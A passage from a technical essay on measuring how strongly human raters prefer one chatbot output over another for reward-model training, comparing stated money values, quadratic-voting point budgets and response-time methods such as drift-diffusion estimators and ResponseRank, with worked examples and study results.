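$$\log M - \log(M-w) = v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = M\,(1-e^{-v})$$

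With $100 to spend, the rater would pay about $1 for an improvement of value 0.01, $63 for one of value 1, and just under $100 for one of value 10. The last improvement is a thousand times as valuable as the first but gets only about a hundred times the money. The payments are nearly proportional to value for small improvements, but they severely understate the value of large ones, such as correcting the medical errors that motivated the method.

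In this model, a rater with twice as much to spend would double every amount. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference between rich and poor raters, but not the compression.

Asking how much money a rater would accept to put up with the worse output would avoid the ceiling, since people can demand more than they own. But asking what people would accept often gives a different value from asking what they would pay, and the OECD lists this disparity among Hausman's three main objections. A yes-or-no question at a fixed price avoids some strategic answers, but Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) find that it yields little information and can make estimates imprecise. It would also mean training a reward model on binary labels again, which stated values were meant to replace.

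It is also unclear whose benefit the amount is supposed to measure. A rater reading a stranger's question about a drug won't be taking the drug, so the better answer may be worth nothing to them personally. Raters presumably imagine being the user, but one could imagine a curious reader and another a patient.

### Language models' stated values

A developer might avoid the cost of human raters by asking a language model what a person would pay. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers are consistent with each other. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, written descriptions of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotel rooms. In some questions, they asked for the most the person would pay for one item. In others, they described two items with prices and asked how much the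 second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

Under quasi-linear utility, a person's answers have to be consistent. If they would pay up to $300 for one room and $400 for another, they should be indifferent between the two when the better room costs $100 more. If they say $150 instead, no single set of values fits all three answers. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so random variation between answers can't explain a persistent mismatch.

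None of the six models was consistent. Five failed the statistical test in all nine groups of questions, and Qwen 3.6 failed in four. Even the best-fitting values left typical errors of 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42–88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2–13%, the answers clearly favoured opposite items, so the item the model recommended depended on the form of the question.

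These results are about travel and housing, not chatbot outputs. Ford and colleagues also didn't test humans, who are inconsistent too. Some of the mismatch could come from wealth effects or binding budgets, which they assume are absent in their test. Still, a developer who collects money values from a language model can't assume the values are on the same scale just because they are all in dollars.

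The same kind of test would work on human raters, using three outputs to one prompt. The amount a rater would pay to move from the worst output to the middle one, plus the amount they would pay to move from the middle one to the best, should equal the amount they would pay to move directly from the worst to the best.

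## Quadratic voting surveys: dividing a fixed budget of points

Raters who named money values for CardinalPrefs could call every improvement valuable, because the amount they gave for one pair didn't limit what they could give for another. Some surveys instead give each respondent a fixed number of points to divide among the items, so putting more points on one item leaves fewer for the others.

### Why free ratings invite exaggeration

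A plain forced choice leaves no room to exaggerate. That changes once a developer gives strong preferences more weight, as NVIDIA's scaled loss does.

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2019), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Understanding Survey Response*, model this problem for political surveys. In a simplified version, a respondent has a true opinion x between −1 and 1 and reports r. Misreporting has a psychological cost of ½(r − x)², and a stronger report brings a gain of kxr because it may influence policy. The best report is then

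$$r = (1+k)\,x$$

up to the end of the scale. If k is 1, a respondent with opinions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on three issues reports 0.4, 1 and 1. The two stronger opinions now look the same, and no later rescaling can separate them.

Paid raters may care less about influence than people with political opinions do, but some will have firm views on what a chatbot should say about religion, and others may choose the top grade out of habit. A fixed budget of points stops both groups from giving every pair the top grade.

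### What a point buys

The simplest way to budget points is constant-sum allocation, in which respondents divide, say, 100 points among the items and each point counts equally. Honest respondents can split the points in proportion to how much each item matters to them, but those who want the most influence have an incentive to put all 100 on the item that matters most, because each point benefits them more there than on any other item.

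Quadratic voting removes this incentive by requiring more points for each further vote on an item. Casting v votes on an item takes v² points, so the first vote takes 1 point, the second 3 more and the third 5 more. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) proposed the rule for yes-or-no public decisions, with voters paying real money. Surveys replace the money with a fixed budget of points, which respondents can use to vote for or against each item.

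Suppose getting their way on item k is worth uₖ to a respondent, and each vote raises the chance of that by p. With a budget of B points, the respondent wants to maximise

$$p\sum_k u_k v_k \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_k v_k^2 \le B$$

A small increase in vₖ brings a gain of puₖ per vote and costs 2vₖ points per vote, so the gain per point is puₖ/2vₖ. If this were higher on one item than on another, the respondent could do better by moving points to it. At the best allocation it is therefore the same on every item, which makes votes proportional to value:

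$$v_k = \sqrt{B}\,\frac{u_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}}$$

This proportionality holds because v votes require v² points. If they required v³ points, the best number of votes would be proportional to the square root of the value.

As an example, give a rater 100 points for three pairs of outputs. Avoiding a dangerous dose is worth 9 to this rater, avoiding a bug in some code is worth 4, and avoiding a rude tone is worth 1. If the rater cares only about influence, the three formats give:

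| Fault | Value | Free scale, 0 to 10 | Constant-sum points | Quadratic votes | Cost of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 9 | 10 | 100 | 9 | 81 |
| Bug in code | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Rude tone | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The votes use 98 points, and the remaining 2 are too few for another vote on any of the three pairs. The last vote on the dose took 17 points for a gain of 9, or 0.53 per point. A tenth would have taken 19 points, for a gain of 0.47 per point, and a fifth vote on the bug would have gained slightly less per point than that.

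The derivation makes several assumptions:

- The respondent wants to influence the result and works out how to do so.
- The values of the items add up, so that the outcome on one doesn't change the value of another.
- Respondents can buy fractions of a vote and have no other use for their points.
- A vote has the same chance of changing the result on every item.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for raters. If the chance differs between pairs, votes become proportional to pₖuₖ. A strategic rater who expects everyone else to reject the dangerous dose would save points for the joke about religion, where opinion is split. The survey would then understate preference strength on the pairs where raters agree. Real voters may also not make this calculation. Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, argue that in large elections people turn out for other reasons, which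 may also affect how many votes they cast.

Raters who cooperate can also get the same votes for fewer points. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, consider such collusion the rule's most concerning disadvantage. If two raters each cast 6 votes on a different pair, they spend 36 points each. If each rater instead casts 3 votes on each pair, both pairs still get 6 votes, but each rater spends only 18 points.

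### Do the votes predict what people do?

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) reports a February 2016 study that asked American voters about ten policies, such as raising the minimum wage. The study randomly assigned 1,095 respondents to a seven-point Likert scale, 1,048 to a quadratic survey with 100 points, and 1,055 to the Likert scale followed by the quadratic survey.

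On the Likert scale, answers to most questions clustered at one or both ends. The quadratic votes formed a rough bell shape. Among people who took both surveys, 13.1% gave the strongest possible Likert answer on at least eight policies, but only 7.2% cast three or more votes on at least eight.

Much of this moderation, which Quarfoot and colleagues present as a benefit, follows from the budget. With 100 points for ten policies, the average squared vote can't exceed 10, so nobody can cast more than about 3.2 votes on every policy. A bell shape therefore isn't evidence that the votes are accurate. The budget may also have led some people to report weak opinions they didn't hold. Surprisingly few people cast zero votes on a policy, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some voted on issues they were neutral about just to use up their points.

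Their better evidence comes from a question about which issues respondents wanted more information on in order to take action. Respondents asked for information in 42.3% of cases where they gave the top Likert answer, and in 42.8% of cases where they cast three or more quadratic votes in favour. But the quadratic votes also showed a difference within this second group, because people who cast exactly three votes asked less often than average and people who cast more asked more often. Ticking a box takes little effort, so the question measures interest better than it measures action.

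Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, used behaviour that required more of respondents. They gave 3,551 Americans one of three surveys on ten policies: a Likert scale, a Likert scale plus a question on how important each issue was to them personally, or a quadratic survey with 100 points. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to donate to a group campaigning on gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

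For each survey, the researchers estimated how much behaviour changed between the lowest and highest answers. The table shows how much larger this change was than with the plain Likert scale, in standard deviations of the behaviour, with standard errors in brackets:

| Behaviour | Likert plus importance | Quadratic survey |
|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.59 (0.14) |
| Donation on immigration | 0.19 (0.10) | 0.37 (0.13) |
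| Length of letter on abortion | 0.38 (0.17) | 0.68 (0.21) |
| Length of letter on minimum wage | 0.08 (0.19) | 0.03 (0.24) |

The quadratic survey did clearly better than the plain scale on three of the four. It clearly beat the scale with the importance question only on gun control donations. A developer could therefore get part of the benefit by adding one importance question to a plain scale.

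The comparison also favours whichever survey has the least spread-out answers. The slope of a regression line equals the correlation times the spread of the behaviour divided by the spread of the answers. If quadratic votes were half as spread out on the common scale but correlated equally well with donations, their slope would be twice as large. Few people have enough points to cast extreme quadratic votes, so this effect probably explains some of the advantage. Cavaillé and colleagues report that noise grew along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed fairly stable.

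The quadratic survey distinguished between people who gave the same answer on the Likert scale. On the Likert scale, nearly everyone strongly favoured equal pay for women and men. In the quadratic survey, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes cast in favour, as one would expect if women care more about the issue.

Both studies compare different people's answers to the same question. For a reward model, it matters more whether one rater's votes on different pairs are in the right proportions. *I Can Show What I Really Like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing that, with two randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. One asked about government spending on social causes and the other about aspects of watching a video. According to *In a nutshell* (2022), a summary from the research group,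 Crowd Dynamics Lab, participants then said how they would divide a $35 prize they might win among the same options. Quadratic votes matched these divisions better than Likert answers did, with a medium to large effect, as long as the point budget wasn't small.

This is encouraging, but some of the better match may come from the donation task itself, which asks people to divide a fixed sum, as a budget survey does and a rating scale does not.

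In a third experiment, neither a budget with linear costs nor quadratic costs without a budget did significantly better than the Likert scale. The lab concludes that the method needs both a budget and quadratic costs. The results were preliminary, and finding no significant difference from Likert doesn't show that linear costs work worse than quadratic costs. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that scarcity alone makes answers more accurate.

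Better measurement may not change decisions. *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, by Bassetti, Chen and Dias, reports a pilot in Brisbane in which councillors received summaries of either quadratic or Likert surveys of residents. Councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally in both groups, with slopes of 0.74 and 0.71. With fewer than 30 councillors, the pilot could have missed a sizeable effect.

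### Time and difficulty

In the study by Quarfoot and colleagues, quadratic voting took 132 seconds on average and the Likert scale took 102, not counting a 90-second introduction to the quadratic software. Respondents revised 35% of their quadratic answers, compared with 8% of their Likert answers. They rated the quadratic survey slightly lower, at 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5. Completion rates were similar (65% and 68%). In *Who cares?*, however, 6% dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1% for the others.

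In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 40 people a quadratic survey on either 6 or 24 social causes. Half used an ordinary list, and half first sorted the causes into positive, neutral and negative. On a 0-to-100 scale, mental workload with the ordinary list averaged 43 for 6 causes and 35 for 24. With sorting, the averages were 35 and 42. Each group had only ten people and scores varied widely, so these differences could easily be chance, and they don't establish whether more items make a budget harder to manage.

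Larger experiments come from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, tested six kinds of ballot, none of them quadratic. These included numerical scores, rankings and "knapsack" ballots, on which voters choose projects whose total cost fits the city's budget. According to *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), the 1,800 participants took about the same time with every format except ranking by value for money, which took longer, and approving a few projects did slightly better than the other formats on every measure.

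People may still prefer dividing points. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes a survey in which respondents tried both a ranked ballot and a constant-sum ballot. They rated the constant-sum ballot 7.63 out of 10 for letting them express their preferences, and the ranked ballot 6.06. Three quarters preferred the constant-sum ballot.

But comparing two things at a time is much faster. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reports that in Boston in 2015, voters took a median of 70 seconds to fill in a knapsack ballot of ten projects and 14 seconds to compare four pairs of projects. Both groups had already seen the projects on the official ballot.

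### A budget for model outputs

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on quadratic votes or on any other fixed budget of points. *QUIVER* (2026), a paper on choosing which preference questions to ask, describes current RLHF as relying almost exclusively on pairwise comparisons. *SoliReward* (2025) sorts labelling methods for reward models into pairwise comparisons, scores for single outputs and yes-or-no labels, with no category for budgets. The case for using budgets with raters therefore rests on surveys about other subjects.

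The main difficulty is that a budget has to cover a batch of pairs. Suppose a rater gets 100 points for ten pairs. The formula gives each pair 3.2 votes whether all ten involve equally bad spelling slips or equally dangerous doses. A developer who trained on the raw votes would once again treat a spelling slip as being as bad as dangerous medical advice. If one dangerous dose shared a batch with nine slips, the rater could put all 100 points on the dose, giving it ten votes and the slips none.

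*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points to the underlying difference: an election picks from a fixed list of options, whereas a reward model has to score any output to any prompt. The developer could put the same reference pair in every batch and divide the votes for each other pair by the votes for the reference pair. But if a rater has 100 points and can cast only whole votes, the largest ratio between two pairs that both get votes is 9 to 1. A ratio of 100 to 1 would require at least 10,001 points.

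Another option is to give each pair its own 100 points, which the rater splits between the two outputs. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) describes a study in which this format gave more detail about priorities than plain choices did but required more mental effort. However, spending points on one pair would no longer leave fewer for the others, so raters would again have an incentive to exaggerate and could answer 100 to 0 every time.

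Judging a batch of output pairs would also take more work than voting on a batch of policy proposals. A policy proposal is a single sentence, but the raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair of outputs. At that rate, a rater would spend between 100 seconds and 50 minutes on ten pairs before starting to weigh them against each other. Revising an early vote may also require rereading two long answers.

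A fixed budget also treats raters equally by giving each the same number of points, whether they care intensely about the whole batch or hardly at all. CardinalPrefs similarly divides each rater's money values by their standard deviation. With real money, as in Lalley and Weyl's proposal, people who care more can buy more votes, but so can richer people.

Raters with the same budget of points can cast different numbers of votes. A rater who puts 100 points on one pair casts 10 votes, while one who casts 3 votes on each of ten pairs casts 30 votes and uses 90 points. If the developer adds up votes, the second rater has more total influence, although the first has more influence on the pair they care about most. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers often explain design choices like these only partially or implicitly, or not at all.

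## Response times: inferring strength from how fast a rater chooses

Raters have to make an extra judgment to give grades, money values or points. A labelling website can record how long a rater takes to choose without adding any work for the rater. The idea is that people decide faster when one option seems much better than when the two seem close.

### The drift-diffusion model

The standard model of choice times is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. In this model, a rater who compares two outputs accumulates evidence about which is better. The running total starts at zero and changes at an average rate v, called the drift, which represents the difference in value between the outputs. Random noise pushes the total up and down. The rater picks the first output if the total reaches a boundary b, and the second if it reaches −b. A more cautious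 rater has a higher boundary.

If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}$$

Here tanh(bv) is the probability of choosing the first output minus the probability of choosing the second. The total always stops at b or −b, so its average final position is b·tanh(bv). It also moves by v per unit of time on average, so its average final position is v times the mean time. Setting the two equal gives the formula for the mean time. When the outputs are equally good, the mean time is b².

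A developer who ignores the times is left with the Bradley–Terry model and a reward gap of 2bv. With b at 1, the model gives:

| Drift v | Probability of choosing the better output | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When drift increases from 2 to 4, raters go from picking the worse output about once in 56 judgments to about once in 3,000. A developer with a few dozen judgments couldn't distinguish the two cases from choices alone. The mean response time nearly halves, however, so response times are still informative. A single time is noisy, since the standard deviation at a drift of 2 is 0.32, about two thirds of the mean.

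### Does the drift measure what matters?

Times could in principle separate the spelling slip from the dangerous medical advice. Suppose again that the slip lowers an output's value by 1 unit and the medical error by 100, and that raters choose the better output 99% of the time in both pairs. If the noise can differ between pairs, with a standard deviation of s, the mean time becomes

$$\frac{b\tanh(bv/s^2)}{v}$$

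The two pairs have equal choice frequencies, so the tanh term is the same for both and the mean time is inversely proportional to v. The boundary serves as a common unit, much as the threshold for calling a tie did.

But real raters would probably take longer to reject the dangerous output than the misspelt one, since they can see a spelling slip at a glance but have to read the medical answers and perhaps look up the dose. The prediction implausibly implies that a rater who took 10 seconds to reject the misspelt output would need only a tenth of a second to reject the dangerous one. The drift in such cases must depend on how easily the rater can tell which output is better, as well as on how much the difference matters, so speed is closer to a measure of confidence than of preference strength.

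*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites experiments on simpler choices, involving favourite colours, delayed payments and lotteries, in which people chose faster when the estimated difference in utility was larger. It also notes the paradox that people spend the most time on the decisions where the least is at stake. The usual explanation is that close values take longer to tell apart. The options in these experiments were of one kind and quick to take in, so a larger difference in value was also easier to see. With chatbot outputs, a larger difference isn't necessarily easier to see.

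### What times reveal without the model

For their main results, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that a person's perceived difference in utility between two options varies from one choice to the next, and that the person chooses faster when the difference is larger, whichever option it favours. These results don't depend on the drift-diffusion model.

Without response times, choice frequencies can't establish which option is better on average unless the analyst makes assumptions about the noise. In one example, a person whose attitude to risk varies chooses between a lottery with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20 and a certain payment of 1. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, so an analyst who assumes symmetric noise will conclude that they prefer it. But they never favour the certain payment by more than 0.83 units of utility, whereas they sometimes favour the lottery by as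 much as 2.31, and on average the lottery is better by 0.05.

The response times in this example are a reason to doubt the majority choice. The fastest fifth of the choices all go to the lottery, because only the lottery ever leads by more than 0.83. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that option x has the higher average utility if, at every cut-off time, x has been chosen at least as often as y. The certain payment is behind at first and ahead at the end, so neither option meets this condition and the test is inconclusive.

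If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank preferences by strength. Suppose people choose A over C with probability p. The right measure of strength is the (1 − p)/p quantile of the response times for choices of A, not their mean or median. If 80% choose A, that is the 25th percentile, and if 90% do, it is about the 11th. A shorter time at that percentile means a stronger preference.

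The reason is that perceived differences between A and C are spread symmetrically around their average, v, which favours A. Differences above 2v are therefore as common as differences below zero, which lead to a choice of C, so both have probability 1 − p. Larger differences produce faster choices, so the fastest fraction (1 − p)/p of the choices for A are those with a difference above 2v. The slowest of these shows how long a choice takes when the difference is exactly 2v. If the same calculation for B's choices over C gives a longer time, B's average advantage over C is smaller than A's, so A can be ranked above B even if nobody compared them.

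Both results require many judgments of the same pair, which most preference datasets don't have. The test for which option is better still works if random delays lengthen response times, as long as the delays are unrelated to the rater's preference. Text length doesn't distort the test either, because all the choices concern the same pair. But the measure of strength compares times from different pairs, so longer texts will make a preference look weaker.

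Response-time methods work better in surveys because many people answer the same question. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times to rank how strongly different groups hold a preference, and other economists have used them to test happiness scales.

### A loss that uses the time

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, apply the drift-diffusion model to training reward models. Code a choice Y as 1 for the first output and −1 for the second, and let T be the time taken. With b at 1, dividing the average choice by the average time gives the drift:

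$$v = \frac{E[Y]}{E[T]}$$

At a drift of 2, for example, the average choice is 0.964 and the average time is 0.482.

With one judgment per pair, the developer has to estimate the expected time from similar pairs, and any error carries over to the drift. If the estimate is 0.40 instead of 0.482, the drift comes out as 2.41. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction that uses a rough first estimate of the drift, r₀, which could come from ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Their loss is

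$$L = \big(Y - (T-\hat t\,)\,r_0 - r\,\hat t\,\big)^2$$

where t̂ is the estimated time and r is the drift to learn. With t̂ at 0.40 and r₀ at 1.8, the best-fitting r is 2.04. The remaining error is proportional to the error in t̂ multiplied by the error in r₀, so it is small if both estimates are fairly good.

In theory, timing choices helps most when preferences are strong. If many raters judge one pair, the variance formulas in the paper imply that one timed choice is worth 1.2 untimed ones at a drift of 0.5, about 7 at a drift of 2, and about 190 at a drift of 4. These figures assume that the drift-diffusion model is exactly right and that the developer knows the boundary.

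All the experiments used simulated response times. In one, small neural networks learned rewards from 2,000 comparisons without being given the boundary. With the boundary at 2.5, the corrected loss cut the squared error of the learned rewards to 10.1, from 20.2 when training on choices alone. It also reduced the value lost by picking the wrong option by 18%. A simpler loss without the correction reduced that value by 16%, so the correction mainly improved the sizes of the rewards, not the choices based on them.

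In their most realistic test, Sawarni and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human preferences between AI-generated images, but replaced the human choices with simulated ones. They took an existing reward model's scores as the true values and generated both choices and response times from the drift-diffusion model. Training with their loss again beat training on choices alone. The experiment shows that the method works when the drift-diffusion model's assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether they hold for people.

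Reading time is a particular problem for text, because the recorded time includes the time to take in the options, and the developer has to subtract it. The method isn't robust to mistakes in the amount subtracted. Sawarni and colleagues argue that such a mistake has only a second-order effect on the result, but their proof covers only its effect on t̂, and the mistake also enters the recorded time, T. Suppose 0.1 units of reading time remain in every record, and the developer estimates t̂ from those records. The correction then averages to zero, and the developer estimates a true drift of 2 as 0.964/0.582, or 1.66. With 0.2 units, the estimate is 1.41. The error grows almost in proportion to the leftover reading time.

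### Ranking times within one rater

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, makes the weaker assumption that a faster choice means a stronger preference only among similar judgments by the same rater. The developer groups comparisons by rater, and perhaps by text length, and sorts each group from fastest to slowest. The developer then trains a reward model so that the gaps between the rewards for the two outputs in each comparison follow that order.

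Suppose a group has two comparisons. Let Δ₁ be the winner's score minus the loser's for the faster choice, and Δ₂ the same for the slower one. The loss is −log of

$$\frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. Ranking it last pushes both real gaps above zero, so the reward model also learns which output the rater chose in each comparison. If the gaps are 2 for the faster choice and 1 for the slower one, the loss is 0.72, and if the gaps are swapped, it is 1.53. With only one comparison in a group, the expression reduces to σ(Δ) and the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

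Kaufmann and colleagues also introduce the Pearson distance correlation, which scores how well a reward model has learned preference strength. For many random pairs of items, they compute the absolute difference in true value and the absolute difference in predicted value. The score is the correlation between the two. It is 1 if the predicted differences are exactly proportional to the true ones and 0 if they are unrelated. Because the score ignores which item in a pair is better, it separates learning the sizes of the differences from learning the order of the items. It requires the true values, so researchers can compute it exactly only in simulations.

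Their simulations had 50 training comparisons in five groups, each with its own random speed. The choices and times came from three different processes:

| Simulated choices and times | Distance correlation, Bradley–Terry | Distance correlation, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
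| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the comparisons to match the results Bradley–Terry achieved with all of them. The gain was smallest on the drift-diffusion data, which is the most realistic of the three datasets and the one where response times are the noisiest guide to strength. Bradley–Terry's scores of around 0.5 also confirm that a reward model learns something about strength from choices alone.

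Without grouping, the method did worse than Bradley–Terry, which doesn't use response times. When it ranked all the times together despite the differences in speed, the distance correlation fell to between 0.33 and 0.42. Shuffling the times within the groups lowered it further, to between 0.23 and 0.27, so at least with this method, using unreliable times is worse than using none.

### Logged times from raters of chatbot outputs

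Echenique, Fallah and colleagues write in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) that standard preference datasets don't yet log response times. MultiPref, a partial exception, records how long each of its 227 raters spent on each comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues used it for what appears to be the only published test of logged response times from raters of language-model outputs.

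They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. For the version that used times, they grouped comparisons by rater and by eight ranges of text length, and ranked them two at a time. Other versions ranked comparisons by the rater's stated strength ("slight" or "clear"), by agreement between the pair's four raters, or at random. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench:

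| Signal used to rank comparisons | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | ±1.0 |
| Random order | 47.7 | ±1.7 |
| Logged time | 47.2 | ±2.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | ±1.2 |
| Agreement | 55.6 | ±0.9 |

Ranking by logged response times did no better than ranking at random, and both did clearly worse than no ranking. On held-out MultiPref pairs, response times again gave almost the same accuracy as random order (72.4% and 72.2%).

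This is a clear failure for these times, but they included more than the decision itself. Raters also had to state the strength of their preference, judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and give reasons for their choice. A rater with a strong preference may have taken longer because they had more to explain. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that a simpler task might give better results, but nobody has shown that yet.

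### Agreement as a substitute for strength

Agreement among raters was the only signal that clearly helped. The agreement score also reflects stated strength, because it counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5. It subtracts the total for the rejected output from the total for the chosen one, then divides by the number of raters. If three raters clearly prefer the chosen output and a fourth slightly prefers it, the score is 0.875. With this signal, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's final RewardBench 2 score using about 30% fewer pairs.

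Training with agreement scores uses 70% of the pairs but 2.8 times as many judgments, because each score needs four judgments, while Bradley–Terry was trained on one per pair. Some of the gain may come from the extra raters. Testing this would require giving Bradley–Terry the same four judgments, for example by training it on the majority choice.

Agreement still doesn't measure preference strength. If two raters clearly prefer the joke about religion and two clearly reject it, the score is zero even though all four have clear preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in 24% of HelpSteer2, raters disagreed about which output was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. A method that ranks by agreement would treat these pairs as if no rater had a strong preference.

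The better benchmark score is therefore evidence that agreement helps a reward model predict which output people prefer. Agreement could help by showing which labels are unreliable, even if it gives no information about how much better one output is than the other.

### The average preference of anonymous raters

Echenique and colleagues instead want to use response times to recover the average drift across raters, even if each rater makes only one choice. Raters have different preferences, and most datasets don't record who they are, so a lukewarm majority can outweigh a minority that cares much more when a reward model is trained on pooled choices.

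Their estimator gives each choice a weight that depends on its time, counts it as positive or negative according to which output won, and averages the results. With a boundary of 1, the weights are approximately:

| Time taken | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

A quick choice for one output can therefore outweigh several slow choices for the other. Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected value of this average equals the average drift for any mix of preferences, and that no other smooth weighting has this property for every drift. When rewards depend on many features, they run an ordinary linear regression with the weighted choices as the outcomes.

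The weights depend on the boundary b, which a developer won't know. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest responses, because evidence takes longer to reach a more distant boundary. They average e^(−λT) over the responses, where T is the response time and λ is large enough that only the shortest times contribute much. As λ grows, minus the logarithm of this average, divided by √(2λ), approaches b. They reduce the remaining bias by combining the results for λ and 4λ.

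This step is sensitive to any reading time left in the data. With 5,000 responses, the paper's recommended λ is about 25. If the true boundary is 1, leaving 0.2 units of reading time in every response time would raise the estimate to roughly 3. The paper discusses adjustments for reading time, but they would have to be accurate for texts of very different lengths.

The more basic assumption is that all raters share one boundary. Echenique and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule based on rankings alone can meet a few basic conditions of efficiency and fairness. Measuring intensity avoids the theorem only if intensities can be compared between people, and the method makes them comparable by assuming that all raters are equally cautious and have equally noisy evidence. If one rater takes longer over everything, the method treats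 that rater's preferences as weaker.

In simulations with varied preferences, the error of a Bradley–Terry estimate stopped falling as the data grew, while the new estimate kept improving. The test on real people used an existing dataset in which 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a payment of 10 delayed by one day to a year. Echenique and colleagues fitted each participant's choices separately and averaged the fits to get a target. They then hid the participants' identities and tried to recover the target from random samples.

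They could compare only the direction of the estimates, which represents the trade-off between money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity to the target was 0.998 for their method and 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley–Terry, or about 4 degrees off instead of 6 or 7. The improvement is real but small, and both estimates were close to the target. It is still the best evidence here that human response times can improve a pooled estimate, because the target came from choices alone. But the result may not carry over to comparisons of essays, which take much longer to read than two amounts and a delay.

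### What else changes a rater's speed

The amount of material a rater has to inspect can hide any effect of preference strength on response time. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) reports a small study in which five people ranked 500 pairs of traffic simulations. They took 0.7 seconds on average when a simulation had one road user and 42.1 seconds when it had 80. This increase is sixty-fold, whereas doubling the drift from 2 to 4 only halves the mean time.

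Grouping pairs by length removes only part of this effect, because a page of code takes longer to check than a page of small talk. Starting the clock once the rater has finished reading doesn't fix the problem either. Raters often decide while they are still reading, and the clock then measures only how long they take to click.

Caution and fatigue distort the measure in opposite directions. If a developer assumes a boundary of 1 and the rater's real boundary is b, dividing the average choice by the average time gives v/b instead of the preference strength v. A rater who doubles the boundary to take extra care over medical questions, where strength matters most, will seem to have half the preference strength. A tired rater who lowers it to 0.7 will seem to have preferences 43% stronger, while making more mistakes. Ranking each rater's times separately removes stable differences in speed between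 raters, but not changes during a long shift. The developer could also group judgments by session, but each group would then have fewer judgments to rank.

Raters might also change their behaviour once they know that time counts. Echenique and colleagues give a choice made in 0.1 units of time a weight of about 9, and the weight keeps growing as the time shrinks. A rater with firm views on religion could exaggerate their strength by clicking at once on every question about it. ResponseRank limits this exaggeration because only the order within a rater's own group counts. Rushing every choice gains nothing, and rushing some makes the rest look weaker, as with a fixed budget of points.

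Careless raters are a problem even if nobody games the system. Raters paid a fixed amount per pair have a reason to hurry, and all of these methods would treat a click made without reading as a sign of a strong preference.

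## Retest studies: do raters give the same strength twice?

If each rater judges a pair only once, the data can't show whether the rater compared the two outputs or clicked without reading them. A simple check is to show the rater the same pair again later and see whether the answer changes.

### Reliability, agreement and validity

Test–retest reliability is how closely a person's answers match when they judge the same thing on two occasions. Agreement between raters is how closely different people's answers match. Validity is whether the answers measure what the developer wants to measure.

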